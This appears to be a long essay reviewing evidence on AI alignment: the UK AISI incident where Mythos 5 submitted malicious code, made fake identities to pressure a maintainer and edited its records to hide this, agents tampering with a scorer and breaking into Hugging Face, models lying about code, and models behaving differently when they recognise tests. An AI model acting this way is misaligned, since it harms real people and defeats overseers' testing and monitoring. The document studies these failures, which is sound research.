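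The material was far too much for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. It made mistakes, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The basic counts are probably sound enough, since no plausible error would turn a handful of messages into 70,000. The finding on motive is less certain, because it depends on what the agents wrote about themselves and on another model's summaries of it.

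### The attack on a software project

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, the institute set seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times in total. It gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure everything the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs.

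In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who approves changes, into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

UK AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete its task. A faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to believe no permitted solution existed, but this can't fully explain the behaviour, because the agent acted the same way in other runs where it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly. UK AISI also blamed itself. It had accepted the risk of internet access for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. It also had not told the agent to leave outsiders alone.

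#### Replaying the attack

During the attack, Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as though they were characters in the test. If it believed this, its failure would be a mistake about the facts. In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation at UK AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

A model on a long task can only take in so much text at once, so it regularly replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue on a simulated internet, where it couldn't hurt anyone. In separate runs, they asked it directly about the maintainer.

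After about four factual additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked in every run the researchers observed, even after 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. Clear instructions had similarly worked on most models in the shutdown experiments.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. A person who uses such assistants would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these arguments, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The investigators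 called this a form of "motivated reasoning", probably driven by a tendency to complete tasks.

Because the maintainer was real, one would expect to find more bad arguments for the false conclusion than for the true one, so the fact that the bad arguments all supported the same conclusion is weaker evidence than it seems. The conflict between what Mythos 5 said when asked and what it did is stronger evidence. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where they said, if asked, that attacking would cause real harm.

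### The case for an early warning

Many researchers who work within the AGI framing saw these incidents as an early form of what they had predicted. One investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot".

Some of the predictions were specific. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein expected a system that was good at maximising reward to seize control of the channel that delivers it, and in 2016 Amodei and colleagues expected worse reward hacking from agents that act over long periods. The agents on the message board worked for days on ways to tamper with their scorer. They also gathered passwords and control over computers, which would have helped with almost any goal. Nobody had told them to do so. UK AISI remarked that deception as a by-product of pursuing a task had been largely theoretical until recently.

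Other details fit less well. An agent that cares only about its own score has no reason to ruin its chances in order to help others. Many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own runs by seeing the flag, so they may have thought they had little to lose, but this doesn't explain why the agents were generally willing to help. An OpenAI researcher mentioned a more ordinary possibility, that the agents had learned to collaborate in training and took requests on the board as instructions.

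The agents were trying to pass a test, and they wrote openly about cheating in reasoning that OpenAI could read. In this they also differed from the schemer in Barak's graphs C and D, which hides long-term goals of its own. The incidents are good evidence for the prediction that a capable agent will do harmful things to finish an ordinary task, but much weaker evidence about whether training produces secret goals.

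### The case for an engineering failure

One critic of this kind of research, who mentions neither incident, argues that people confuse two kinds of misaligned model. One kind pursues its own aims against people's interests, and the other only fails to do what its developers trained it to do. The critic thinks present models are dangerous because they are messy and fail unpredictably. On this view, a model given conflicting objectives will pick one and act on it, which shows that it can reason and that its alignment is fragile. The critic compares treating this as evidence about dangerous future AI to predicting that future AI will be very spiritual because a chatbot can write about the oneness of all things.

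This argument works best against experiments with invented scenarios, where a model may be playing along. It is harder to apply to the incidents, because nobody had written a story about deception for the agents to continue, and the companies and people they attacked were real. The critic also claimed that models can't stay consistent when researchers slightly reword a prompt, let alone coordinate a long deception. That claim no longer holds after the Hugging Face attack. The agents often coordinated poorly, and some crashed their own machines or got into disputes, but hundreds of them kept trying to deceive the scorer for days.

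However, the misbehaviour was also messy. The agents attacked Hugging Face partly because the benchmark contained many impossible tasks, and they were trying to get past a check that OpenAI had not switched on. Mythos 5 gave one answer when asked about the maintainer but acted on a different one while working on a task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have generalised better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. This is a training failure that can be explained without a hidden plan.

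Both incidents were alignment failures whichever explanation is right, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) uses that term for what Mythos 5 did. People who call the incidents engineering failures and people who call them warnings can therefore agree about what happened. They disagree about whether better training will reduce the fault, or whether it will become more dangerous as agents get better at achieving their goals. Even a messy agent can do a lot of damage if it is persistent and good at hacking.

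### Lessons from research on apes

A year before the incidents, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, had proposed standards for this kind of evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. One chimpanzee, Washoe, became famous for signing "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Herbert Terrace, who ran a similar project with a chimpanzee called Nim, later reviewed the recordings and found Nim had mostly been imitating his teachers.

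Summerfield and colleagues thought scheming research was making some of the same mistakes. It relied on striking anecdotes, often lacked control conditions and a clear theory to test, and described models in terms of beliefs and desires without establishing that these applied. They wanted researchers to state hypotheses in advance, include control conditions, and claim no more than the results support.

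By these standards, the Hugging Face investigation describes the agents' behaviour well but explains it poorly. It counted messages and participants rather than relying on one memorable quotation. But it had no control condition, because the investigators couldn't rerun the model with solvable tasks or without the message board. The agents' talk of honouring commitments to the group might reflect something like loyalty, or it might be how a model trained on human writing phrases a request.

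UK AISI's investigation comes closer to what Summerfield and colleagues asked for. Järviniemi and colleagues hypothesised that Mythos 5 attacked because it thought its targets were simulated, then changed the evidence to see whether the attacks stopped. They also compared several models. "Motivated reasoning" is the sort of phrase Summerfield and colleagues warned about, but the investigators tied it to things they could count. They concede that their evidence for what caused it is indirect, because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

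### Safety as engineering

The arguments so far concern what went on in the models, but people who study deployed systems would start with real failures. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe compared Amodei and colleagues' five problems with accidents involving real AI systems. They found that the five problems covered a range of what had gone wrong, but that a fuller account also had to include the organisations and people around a system. They would begin by examining who deployed the failed system, what its operators assumed, and why the safeguards did not work.

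Both incidents support this approach. UK AISI's list of causes includes a faulty prompt, monitoring that wasn't designed to work in real time, and an old decision about internet access. The institute is now limiting internet access, adding live monitoring and checking that its tasks are solvable. OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks and a shared software store that wasn't built to keep its users apart. Better test design might have prevented both attacks, even if nobody finds out what the models were trying to do.

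In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) similarly argues for treating AI as the latest in a line of hazardous technologies. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and medicine build in redundancy, monitor continuously and revise their rules as evidence accumulates. She would put basic safeguards and a confidential database of near misses, like aviation's, ahead of work on extinction. She responds to the objection that present fixes won't scale to superintelligence by arguing that safety engineering has always been incremental. Early aircraft inspections, for example, grew into today's strict rules through decades of learning from failures.

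The incidents show a weakness in the comparison with aeroplanes. The agents on the message board studied the check they expected to face and developed tools to defeat it, which an aeroplane can't do, so a safeguard that stops one generation of agents may not stop the next. Learning from failures also requires that people survive them and can still correct the system, and Soares and Fallenstein had argued that with a superintelligence they might not. Kasirzadeh accepts that AI presents fundamentally different challenges, but still thinks the same kind of gradual improvement could guide the standards.

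Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, and reject superintelligence as a useful guide to policy. They would prioritise research that helps people keep control without relying on the model to behave well, through monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and giving each system only the access it needs. Kapoor's work with Rabanser on measuring reliability fits this programme. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, partly because organisations would want to see a system work reliably in minor roles before trusting it with important ones.

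The incidents support Narayanan and Kapoor's remedies better than they support this last argument. The most obvious failure at both organisations was the failure to restrict the agents' access. But nobody at OpenAI decided, after a trial period, to trust those agents with the means to attack another company. The agents gained those means during a test, before the model had been given any job. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that nothing catastrophic followed, and that the tests were unusual because the organisations wanted to see how well the models could hack. UK AISI, however, says that in its own case the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow, and depended on the vigilance of people like the maintainer.

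The two Princeton researchers' best-known critics belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects superintelligence soon. In 2025 the group argued that people were already adopting AI much faster than they had adopted earlier technologies, and that AI could speed up its own development. In a joint essay that November, members of the group and the two researchers agreed that AI would be a normal technology until somebody builds strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived in the near future. They disagree largely about whether and when strong AGI will arrive, and a break-in by present agents can't resolve that disagreement.

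### Why incidents give no rate

A single case can prove that a failure is possible, and two good investigations can reveal a fair amount about the conditions in which it occurs. In both incidents, the agents had a hard or impossible hacking task, a long time to work on it, and more access to the outside world than their operators realised or had thought through. It is much harder to estimate how often such failures occur.

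Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs at UK AISI, or 21 percent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models got into real systems during tests. After finding them, the company scanned roughly 481 million records from tests, training and other internal use and found no others as serious, which gives a rate of less than one in a hundred million. The two figures are compatible because the first comes from a single difficult hacking test with internet access, while the second comes from a huge collection in which most agents probably had no opportunity to attack anyone. The scan could also have missed cases, as an earlier, smaller one had.

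Järviniemi and colleagues tried to get a more general figure by building 100 simulated hacking challenges. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and looked at the reasons the models gave in their written reasoning when they stopped short of it:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
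| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

Two models scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into difficulties, so its score is weak evidence of how it would behave if the attack were easier. OpenAI's next two models were more capable and scored 7 and 32 percent.

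Anthropic's models seem to show the opposite trend, since those released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often. But they were also much more likely to raise the possibility that they were in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2 percent of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement is real. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also uncertain, because in 89 percent of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it might have behaved differently on the real internet.

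It is also hard to predict from the causes of the Hugging Face attack how future models will behave. If impossible tasks were the main reason for it, repairing the benchmarks may prevent another. If OpenAI's training made its agents so persistent that they will look for a way round any obstacle, a more capable model with the same training could be more dangerous even on tasks it can solve. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* allows that both may have contributed, describing reward hacking as a common problem and persistence as valuable but able to amplify misalignment.

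To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train similar models with different amounts of reward for persistence, then give them solvable and impossible tasks. In July, METR had called for similar investigations into the motives behind serious incidents and how training produced them. An investigation of the Hugging Face attack would naturally start with the internal model that most of the agents ran on, but OpenAI has also closed that model to its own researchers.

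## Why results on weaker systems may not carry over

Even a full explanation of the Hugging Face attack would explain only those agents. Researchers who doubt that such findings will hold for much more capable systems have several reasons, which people often conflate. People can still check most of what present systems do. A system may know that it is being tested. Nobody could correct a mistake that let a system take control from people. And "alignment" may refer to one problem in a product and a different one in a superintelligence. Any of these could be true without the others, and each has drawn its own replies.

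### People can still check the work

In November 2025 Hubinger reviewed the reasons for expecting alignment to be hard. For each, he asked whether researchers had solved the problem, found that it wasn't one, or just not met it yet. He used a scale by Chris Olah, a colleague at Anthropic, on which alignment might be as hard as building a steam engine, carrying out the Apollo programme, or settling whether P equals NP, an open problem in computer science. If developers only have to remove faults that people can see, alignment is about as hard as building a steam engine, and Hubinger expects them to manage it. He thinks it could still be as hard as the Apollo programme, and that the good behaviour of present models does little to rule this out.

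One of Hubinger's reasons concerns oversight. Researchers can usually find a fault in a present model by reading what it wrote. They then change the training and read more to see whether the fault has gone. This works because a person can tell what the model should have done. People supervising a system smarter than themselves often couldn't tell, so they wouldn't know which faults to fix or whether a fix had worked. Hubinger thought that developers had not really met this problem by 2025. Models helped people get through long transcripts, but only because there was so much to read. The Hugging Face records were also very long but written in plain words.

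There is a little evidence about work that is harder to check. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports that his team spent a good part of 2025 on scalable oversight for "hard fuzzy tasks", whose answers have no clear-cut marking method, and made little progress. The team's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has reliable answers don't benefit from reasoning, so its methods had nothing to improve. If so, the disappointing result may come from a shortage of good test tasks. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research is a little more encouraging, saying in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that basic methods of scalable oversight have worked better than he expected, but that a lot will break down once models are far more capable than people.

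#### Three ways training could go wrong

Hubinger's other reason concerns motives. A developer wants a model to behave well for the right reasons, because then it should also behave well where nobody can check. At the beginning of 2024 he had described three ways in which training might fail to produce such a model, and given each a probability of being catastrophic. He reviewed them two years later:

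| What could go wrong | Chance of catastrophe, early 2024 | View in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone produces a misaligned model | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Seen, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks produces an agent with its own goals | 20–25% | Hardly met yet |

He lowered only the first estimate, which was already the smallest. He and his co-authors had argued in 2023 that a system trained purely to predict text should remain a predictor and not become an agent, and this has held so far for much larger models.

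The middle row depends on the idea that a language model can play many characters, and that reinforcement learning selects the ones that score well. Hubinger imagines four characters, two that resemble AIs from fiction and two that behave as the model guesses a real superintelligence would. Each pair has one aligned and one misaligned character. A weak model is bad at imitating a superintelligence, so the second pair score poorly and training selects against them. A stronger model imitates one better, so training may favour them. Hubinger thinks the blackmail in earlier tests came from something like the misaligned AI of fiction, which is melodramatic and easy to spot. He expects a character based on a real superintelligence to hide much better.

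The same training could select a different character in a more capable model, because that model is better at portraying characters. This is one of the few arguments in the dispute with a specific mechanism for why results might not transfer. It is speculative, since nobody has shown that present training selects among characters in this way.

The threat in the bottom row worries Hubinger most, and his argument for it has four steps:

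1. Companies will want AI that can pursue goals in the world over long periods, such as an AI chief executive. Training on such tasks rewards gathering resources and influence.
2. Enough of this training will produce a coherent agent with long-term goals, and not just bring out a character that pretraining had already supplied.
3. Most agents like this will pretend to be aligned during training, so that their goals survive until they are in use.
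4. From then on, training that rewards only results has no effect on the goals, which can be anything.

He thought developers had not yet done enough of the first two steps for the danger to appear, so on his account its absence in present models doesn't count against the argument. That is logically sound, but it also means the argument hasn't been tested.

#### What pretraining has already shown

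Some researchers reply that the evidence already bears on the hard part. One critic of Hubinger's essay argued that, before 2020, people who expected a catastrophe pictured artificial intelligence as a ruthless optimiser. The systems developers later built seem more like a multitude of people, and the critic thinks this failed prediction should lower confidence in the rest of what those people believed.

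Transformer makes the same contrast with AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind system that mastered Go by playing millions of games against itself. In 2019 it wasn't clear how anyone would teach human values to such a system. Language models learn a good deal about values from human text, and the alignment researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso says the models now understand those values "fairly innately".

The reply is strongest for pretraining, where Hubinger had already lowered his estimate, and weaker for the other two threats. AlphaGo Zero learned by reinforcement learning, which takes up a growing share of the computing power used in training. Developers may therefore be moving back towards the kind of system that worried people in 2019.

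Others dispute the premise that present models are well aligned. If they are right, there is no good result to extrapolate to future systems. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes much of the models' misbehaviour to a mix of motives that did well in training and that together resemble a drive to appear successful at the task. The essay finds no coherent hidden goal or deliberate sabotage, and mostly blames poor incentives in reinforcement learning. It still treats the problem as one that would eventually be catastrophic if nobody solved it.

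### The system may know that it is being tested

If researchers change a model's training and then catch it deceiving them less often, they may have made it more honest, made it better at deception, or taught it to deceive only where nobody will notice. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made this point in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, on his blog Cold Takes. He named the problem after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who hid his doping so well that he seemed unusually clean for years. In 2023, when the problem was still mostly a prediction, Ajeya Cotra gave a talk on it called *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*.

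This became a practical problem in September 2025, when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the measured rate of misalignment unexpectedly fell to 0 percent. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic then made the model less aware that it was being tested. They compared its internal activity on two contrasting prompts, found a direction in that activity associated with being tested, and subtracted that direction while the model ran. The model's misalignment rate rose to about 8 percent.

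The experiment shows that the original 0 percent was wrong, but it doesn't give the model's true rate. The 8 percent could be too low because the team only partly suppressed the awareness. It could also be too high, because changing a model's internal activity can have side effects, which may have caused some of the misbehaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which retells the case, considers ruling out side effects a core difficulty of such work.

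Models may learn to recognize tests from different kinds of training. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research suggests that Sonnet 4.5 learned this mostly during alignment training, while an OpenAI model he had studied seemed to learn it during training meant to make it more capable. If alignment training can teach a model to recognize alignment tests, it can also make its own results harder to measure.

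#### How much it matters

In January 2026, Leike judged that evaluation awareness had played only a "pretty minor role" in the improvement in Anthropic's audit results. This is compatible with the Sonnet 4.5 result. Suppose, with invented figures, that an old model misbehaves in 40 percent of tests and a new one in none, but the new one's real rate is 8 percent. Then 32 of the 40 points of apparent improvement are real, yet a developer who concluded from the tests that the new model never misbehaves would still be badly mistaken.

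His estimate also covered the models of 2025, and later models consider far more often whether they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), covers several properties that let a monitor catch an agent doing something wrong. The institute warned in May that these properties were likely to erode, and its tests since then indicate that many are weakening, some faster than it expected.

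A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting differently because of it, so other figures are meant to measure behaviour more directly. For its system card, Anthropic had an investigator with access to a model's internals review each audit transcript, and a judge then scored how far awareness of being tested had shaped what the model did. This awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 32 percent of transcripts for Opus 5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 43 percent for Mythos 5.2. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the size or even the direction of the effect. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, gives an earlier figure: Mythos Preview privately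 considered that it was being tested in about 29 percent of transcripts. The figures of 29, 43 and 96 percent should not be read as a trend, because each measures something different.

The most direct measurement so far is a small one in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, where peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with an extra line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

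| Model | Took the shortcut, ordinary prompt | Took the shortcut, told of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The extra line made little difference to the older model but cut the newer one's cheating by about four-fifths. Four days earlier, peralice had published a post about how often models keep cheating even when it is obvious that they are in a test. With the newer model's result, a conclusion about a whole generation of models no longer held.

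Fable 5.2 looked almost unbelievably honest on the wider benchmark that this task came from, cheating in roughly 10 percent of runs, against 30 percent for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But a closer reading showed that it had sometimes lied about what its code did. It also exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task, and overall it seemed to lie, overclaim and take advantage of weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. The work took a couple of days and the comparison used a single environment, so peralice calls the result very tentative.

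#### Which results survive

A model that believes it is being tested does not necessarily behave better. Fable 5.2 cheated less when told it was in a benchmark, but in July 2026 Mythos 5 attacked real targets that it seemed to think were part of a test. The effect of such a belief probably depends on what the model thinks the examiners are looking for.

Tests can still be useful when a model suspects it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that the situation may be simulated. Good behaviour from such a model deserves less trust, because a misaligned model would have a reason to behave well during a test.

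Developers can get better results by making tests more realistic, for instance by drawing them from records of how their own staff use a model. Hubinger favours this but expects models to recognise such tests eventually, since the records always describe the past. He has more hope for examining what happens inside the model. A more capable model can pretend more convincingly, but it isn't obvious that it gets better at not thinking about the pretence. Anthropic also asks Claude, in the document that sets out its intended character, to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being observed. If training achieved that, a model's awareness of being tested wouldn't distort the results, but developers would need a test to find out whether training had achieved it.

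### No second try

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares distinguish between the periods before and after an AI becomes able to overpower humanity. Developers can study and correct an AI's failures in the first period, but a failure in the second is final. Even a perfect test has to be run before that point, so safety methods have to work the first time they are needed afterward.

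Karnofsky had described something similar as the King Lear problem. Lear judged his daughters while he still held the throne, and learned what two of them were like only after he gave it up. An AI trying to avoid being modified may behave well while people decide its future and stop once they no longer do. Karnofsky compares this with Volkswagen, whose engines switched on their emissions controls only in the laboratory and emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road. Regulators could catch Volkswagen by testing cars on real roads, but nobody can safely test an AI by giving it a real opportunity to take over.

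In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, considers "generalization without room for mistakes" the most fundamental part of the problem of giving AIs safe motives. Developers always depend on a system generalising from its training to new situations, but some of those situations don't allow even one bad result.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that research should focus on worlds in which developers can't see problems and fix them as they go. If they can, he reasons, people will probably survive regardless of what researchers do now, so most of the worlds in which AI kills everyone are ones in which this trial and correction fails. His argument doesn't show how likely those worlds are, and gradualists, who expect capability to grow in manageable steps, think they are unlikely.

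#### The gradualists' replies

Garriga-Alonso says he quit his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He argues that developers can fail many times and learn from it. He doesn't expect any new model to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, because he thinks such a model would need too much capital, models improve relatively slowly during training, and progress so far has been extremely smooth. Leike also expects to adjust safeguards from one model to the next.

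Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. His new estimate applies even if alignment makes no further progress. Dario Amodei of Anthropic is less optimistic, and puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. He expects problems especially when systems go from being less powerful than people to being more powerful, because they can then do many more things, including hiding what they do. These are personal judgements, and the size of Dalrymple's revision suggests that the evidence only loosely constrains them.

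One reply to Hubinger compares the gradualist plan to mathematical induction. The base case is Claude 3 Opus, which Hubinger admires. In the inductive step, an aligned model *N* can help to align model *N* + 1. The new model will be less intelligent than model *N* for most of its training, so developers can instil good values early and preserve them.

In mathematics, each step of an induction is certain. Here each step has some chance of going wrong, and critics of the plan compare it to rolling dice over and over. The table shows how small risks accumulate, assuming that the steps are independent and that nobody notices or repairs a failure:

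| Chance that alignment survives each step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Gradualists would reject the assumption that nobody repairs a failure. They are right about present models, since developers have removed several faults between one model and the next. The calculation becomes relevant if models learn to hide their faults, or if people can no longer follow the models' work. The argument about second tries therefore depends heavily on the earlier arguments about checking and testing. If people could always recognise a failure while it was small, the last step before an AI could take over would look much like the steps before it.

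#### Strange motives

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that training gives a model a tangle of inhuman drives that happen to earn reward. In their view, the same drives lead to catastrophe when the system becomes more powerful or meets unfamiliar situations.

Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI's drives may be strange without being dangerous, because an AI with alien motives can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. If present models already behave well because of a tangle of strange drives, stronger models with such drives might behave as well or better. Similarly, image classifiers seem to sort pictures in a somewhat inhuman way and still get most of them right.

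One critic answered that the comparison works only while a person approves or rejects the results, because that person's judgement then determines what "acceptable" means. When the system acts alone, or does things too complicated for anyone to follow, it has to rely on its own estimate of what people would accept. That estimate may have matched human judgement on every case in training and still differ from it elsewhere. The critic called this "malgeneralization" because the system generalises well, but to the wrong thing.

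#### Making room for mistakes

How much room there is for mistakes depends partly on what people do. One essay on technical alignment plans objects that Wentworth treats the possibility of trial and error as fixed. Developers can raise the odds that a method will generalise, and they can reduce how far it has to generalise. Instead of making a large jump, a laboratory can move to a slightly stronger model, test it where a failure would be survivable, and wait before the next step, so that it relies less on extrapolation. The essay concedes that most of this would require AI companies and countries to compete much less fiercely.

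### Two meanings of "alignment"

Some of the disagreement may come from different uses of the word "alignment". Another 2026 essay, written partly in answer to Leike, Hubinger and Barak, distinguishes product alignment from superintelligence alignment. Product alignment means that a system does roughly what its users ask, as far as anyone can observe. Superintelligence alignment means knowing how to build a mind that would be good for people even if it became far more capable than they are. The writer claims that "alignment" originally had the second meaning, that AI companies now mostly use it for the first, and that news of progress on product alignment has given the field a false sense of security.

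According to the essay, an obedient system isn't aligned in the original sense if people can use it to discover a new way of building AI that breaks its own safeguards, or to write code that tricks other models into doing dangerous research. These two tests are demanding because they hold a system responsible for what others do with its work.

A commenter agreed with the claim but thought the label didn't explain why the two should differ, and suggested the terms "local" and "asymptotic" alignment. A locally aligned system behaves well at its current level of capability. An asymptotically aligned system comes with strong evidence that it will get better at seeking good outcomes as it becomes more capable. That evidence could be a mathematical proof or experiments, though the commenter doubted that current experiments could provide it. The essayist agreed that these terms were more precise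 but found them less catchy.

The new terms do help to separate how well a model is aligned now from how well its successors will be. Suppose two models each misjudge what people want in 1 case in 1,000. If one model's successors get it wrong in 1 case in 10,000 and the other's in 1 in 100, the two models are equally well aligned locally but very different asymptotically. Testing only the original models would not reveal this difference.

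#### Objections

Another commenter called the standard unreasonable because the same action can be good or bad, and a model that can't observe the outside world can't always determine which. For example, a well-meaning model might write code that breaks another model's safeguards because a safety researcher needs it to build a defence. The writer replied that a world containing a strong superintelligence needs a system that nobody can use for destruction, whether or not that standard is reasonable.

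A third person disagreed that the burden has to fall on the model, since governments could watch for dangerous AI projects as they watch for nuclear weapons. And if everybody could obtain and retrain a superintelligence, demanding that it resist all misuse would probably be hopeless. Whether a system is aligned enough would then depend on the society around it, which neither pair of terms captures.

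Commenters also disagreed about who bears the burden of proof. The one who had objected to the standard saw no evidence that present methods would fail on stronger models, and suggested that each model might hold its learned values more deeply than the last. Another asked for evidence that the methods would succeed, and wanted companies to prove safety before proceeding. Both point to the same lack of evidence but disagree about what developers should do in the meantime, and defining alignment can't resolve that disagreement.

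Finally, the label "product alignment" fits some current work badly, because that work aims at more than making a product do as it is told. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to do more than comply, and wants it to refuse or redirect people when appropriate. Whether this is a start on superintelligence alignment is a matter of opinion, as the commenter who raised the point admitted.

### Theory extrapolates too

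The essay arguing for more room for mistakes holds that every technical plan shares this weakness, including theoretical work, which these doubts are often used to support. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so a theorist reasoning about one has to rely on a picture of the world drawn from experience without one.

Its example is Newton's law of gravity, which predicted the motions of the planets very well but couldn't account for a slight shift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers tried to save the law by proposing an unseen planet, Vulcan. Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the shift. It differs noticeably from Newton's theory where gravity is strong, as it is near the Sun. Newton's theory had worked nearly everywhere people had checked it, but it failed in a more extreme case.

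This also complicates Yudkowsky's story about the rocket and the cannonball. Newton's laws would get a rocket to the Moon, but people could trust them for that because they had checked them against the Moon's motion. The same objection applies to any claim that a future AI will resemble the agent in the five-and-ten theorem, though not to the theorem itself as mathematics.

The comparison doesn't make theory and experiment equally reliable. Astronomers discovered the problem with Mercury because they could observe its orbit. Neither theorists nor experimenters can observe a superintelligence yet, so the field judges much of its work by what respected researchers think of it.

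### No theory of generalisation

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a similar view of his own company's work. In *An Alien Mind* (6 September 2026), he calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment. As models become more intelligent, people put them in situations less and less like their training. "We do not have a satisfactory theory of generalization," he writes, and he thinks one is unlikely to come soon without help from more powerful AI.

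He divides the subject differently from the critics of product alignment, into goal alignment and value alignment. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal it has been given. Value alignment is whether it follows broad principles when its instructions are unclear or conflicting, or when the situation is unfamiliar or hostile. Both apply to present systems, but he considers value alignment more important in the long run.

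Developers mainly train for alignment in two ways, and Pachocki describes how each breaks down:

- They reward a model during reinforcement learning for following a written set of rules or principles. This works well on average, but it depends on which situations the training covered. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people and broke into the company's computers anyway.
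- They build on good behaviour that the model has picked up from text, for example by adding suitable documents to its training data. Hard training on difficult goals can then wear this down, as the model learns to bend its well-meaning thoughts until they permit whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki thinks that a recent incident with another company's model probably showed this.

The first weakness is that coverage is inevitably incomplete for a system that does things nobody has done before. The second is a problem for the argument by induction, which depends on instilling good values early and keeping them through the rest of training.

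OpenAI has no theory for predicting how far an alignment method will generalise, so Pachocki considers the ability to check methods by experiment arguably even more important than the methods themselves. OpenAI mainly checks by reading a model's written reasoning, which it tries not to reward or punish so that the model has no incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki reports that this is becoming less dependable because reasoning is now mixed with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI does have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any.

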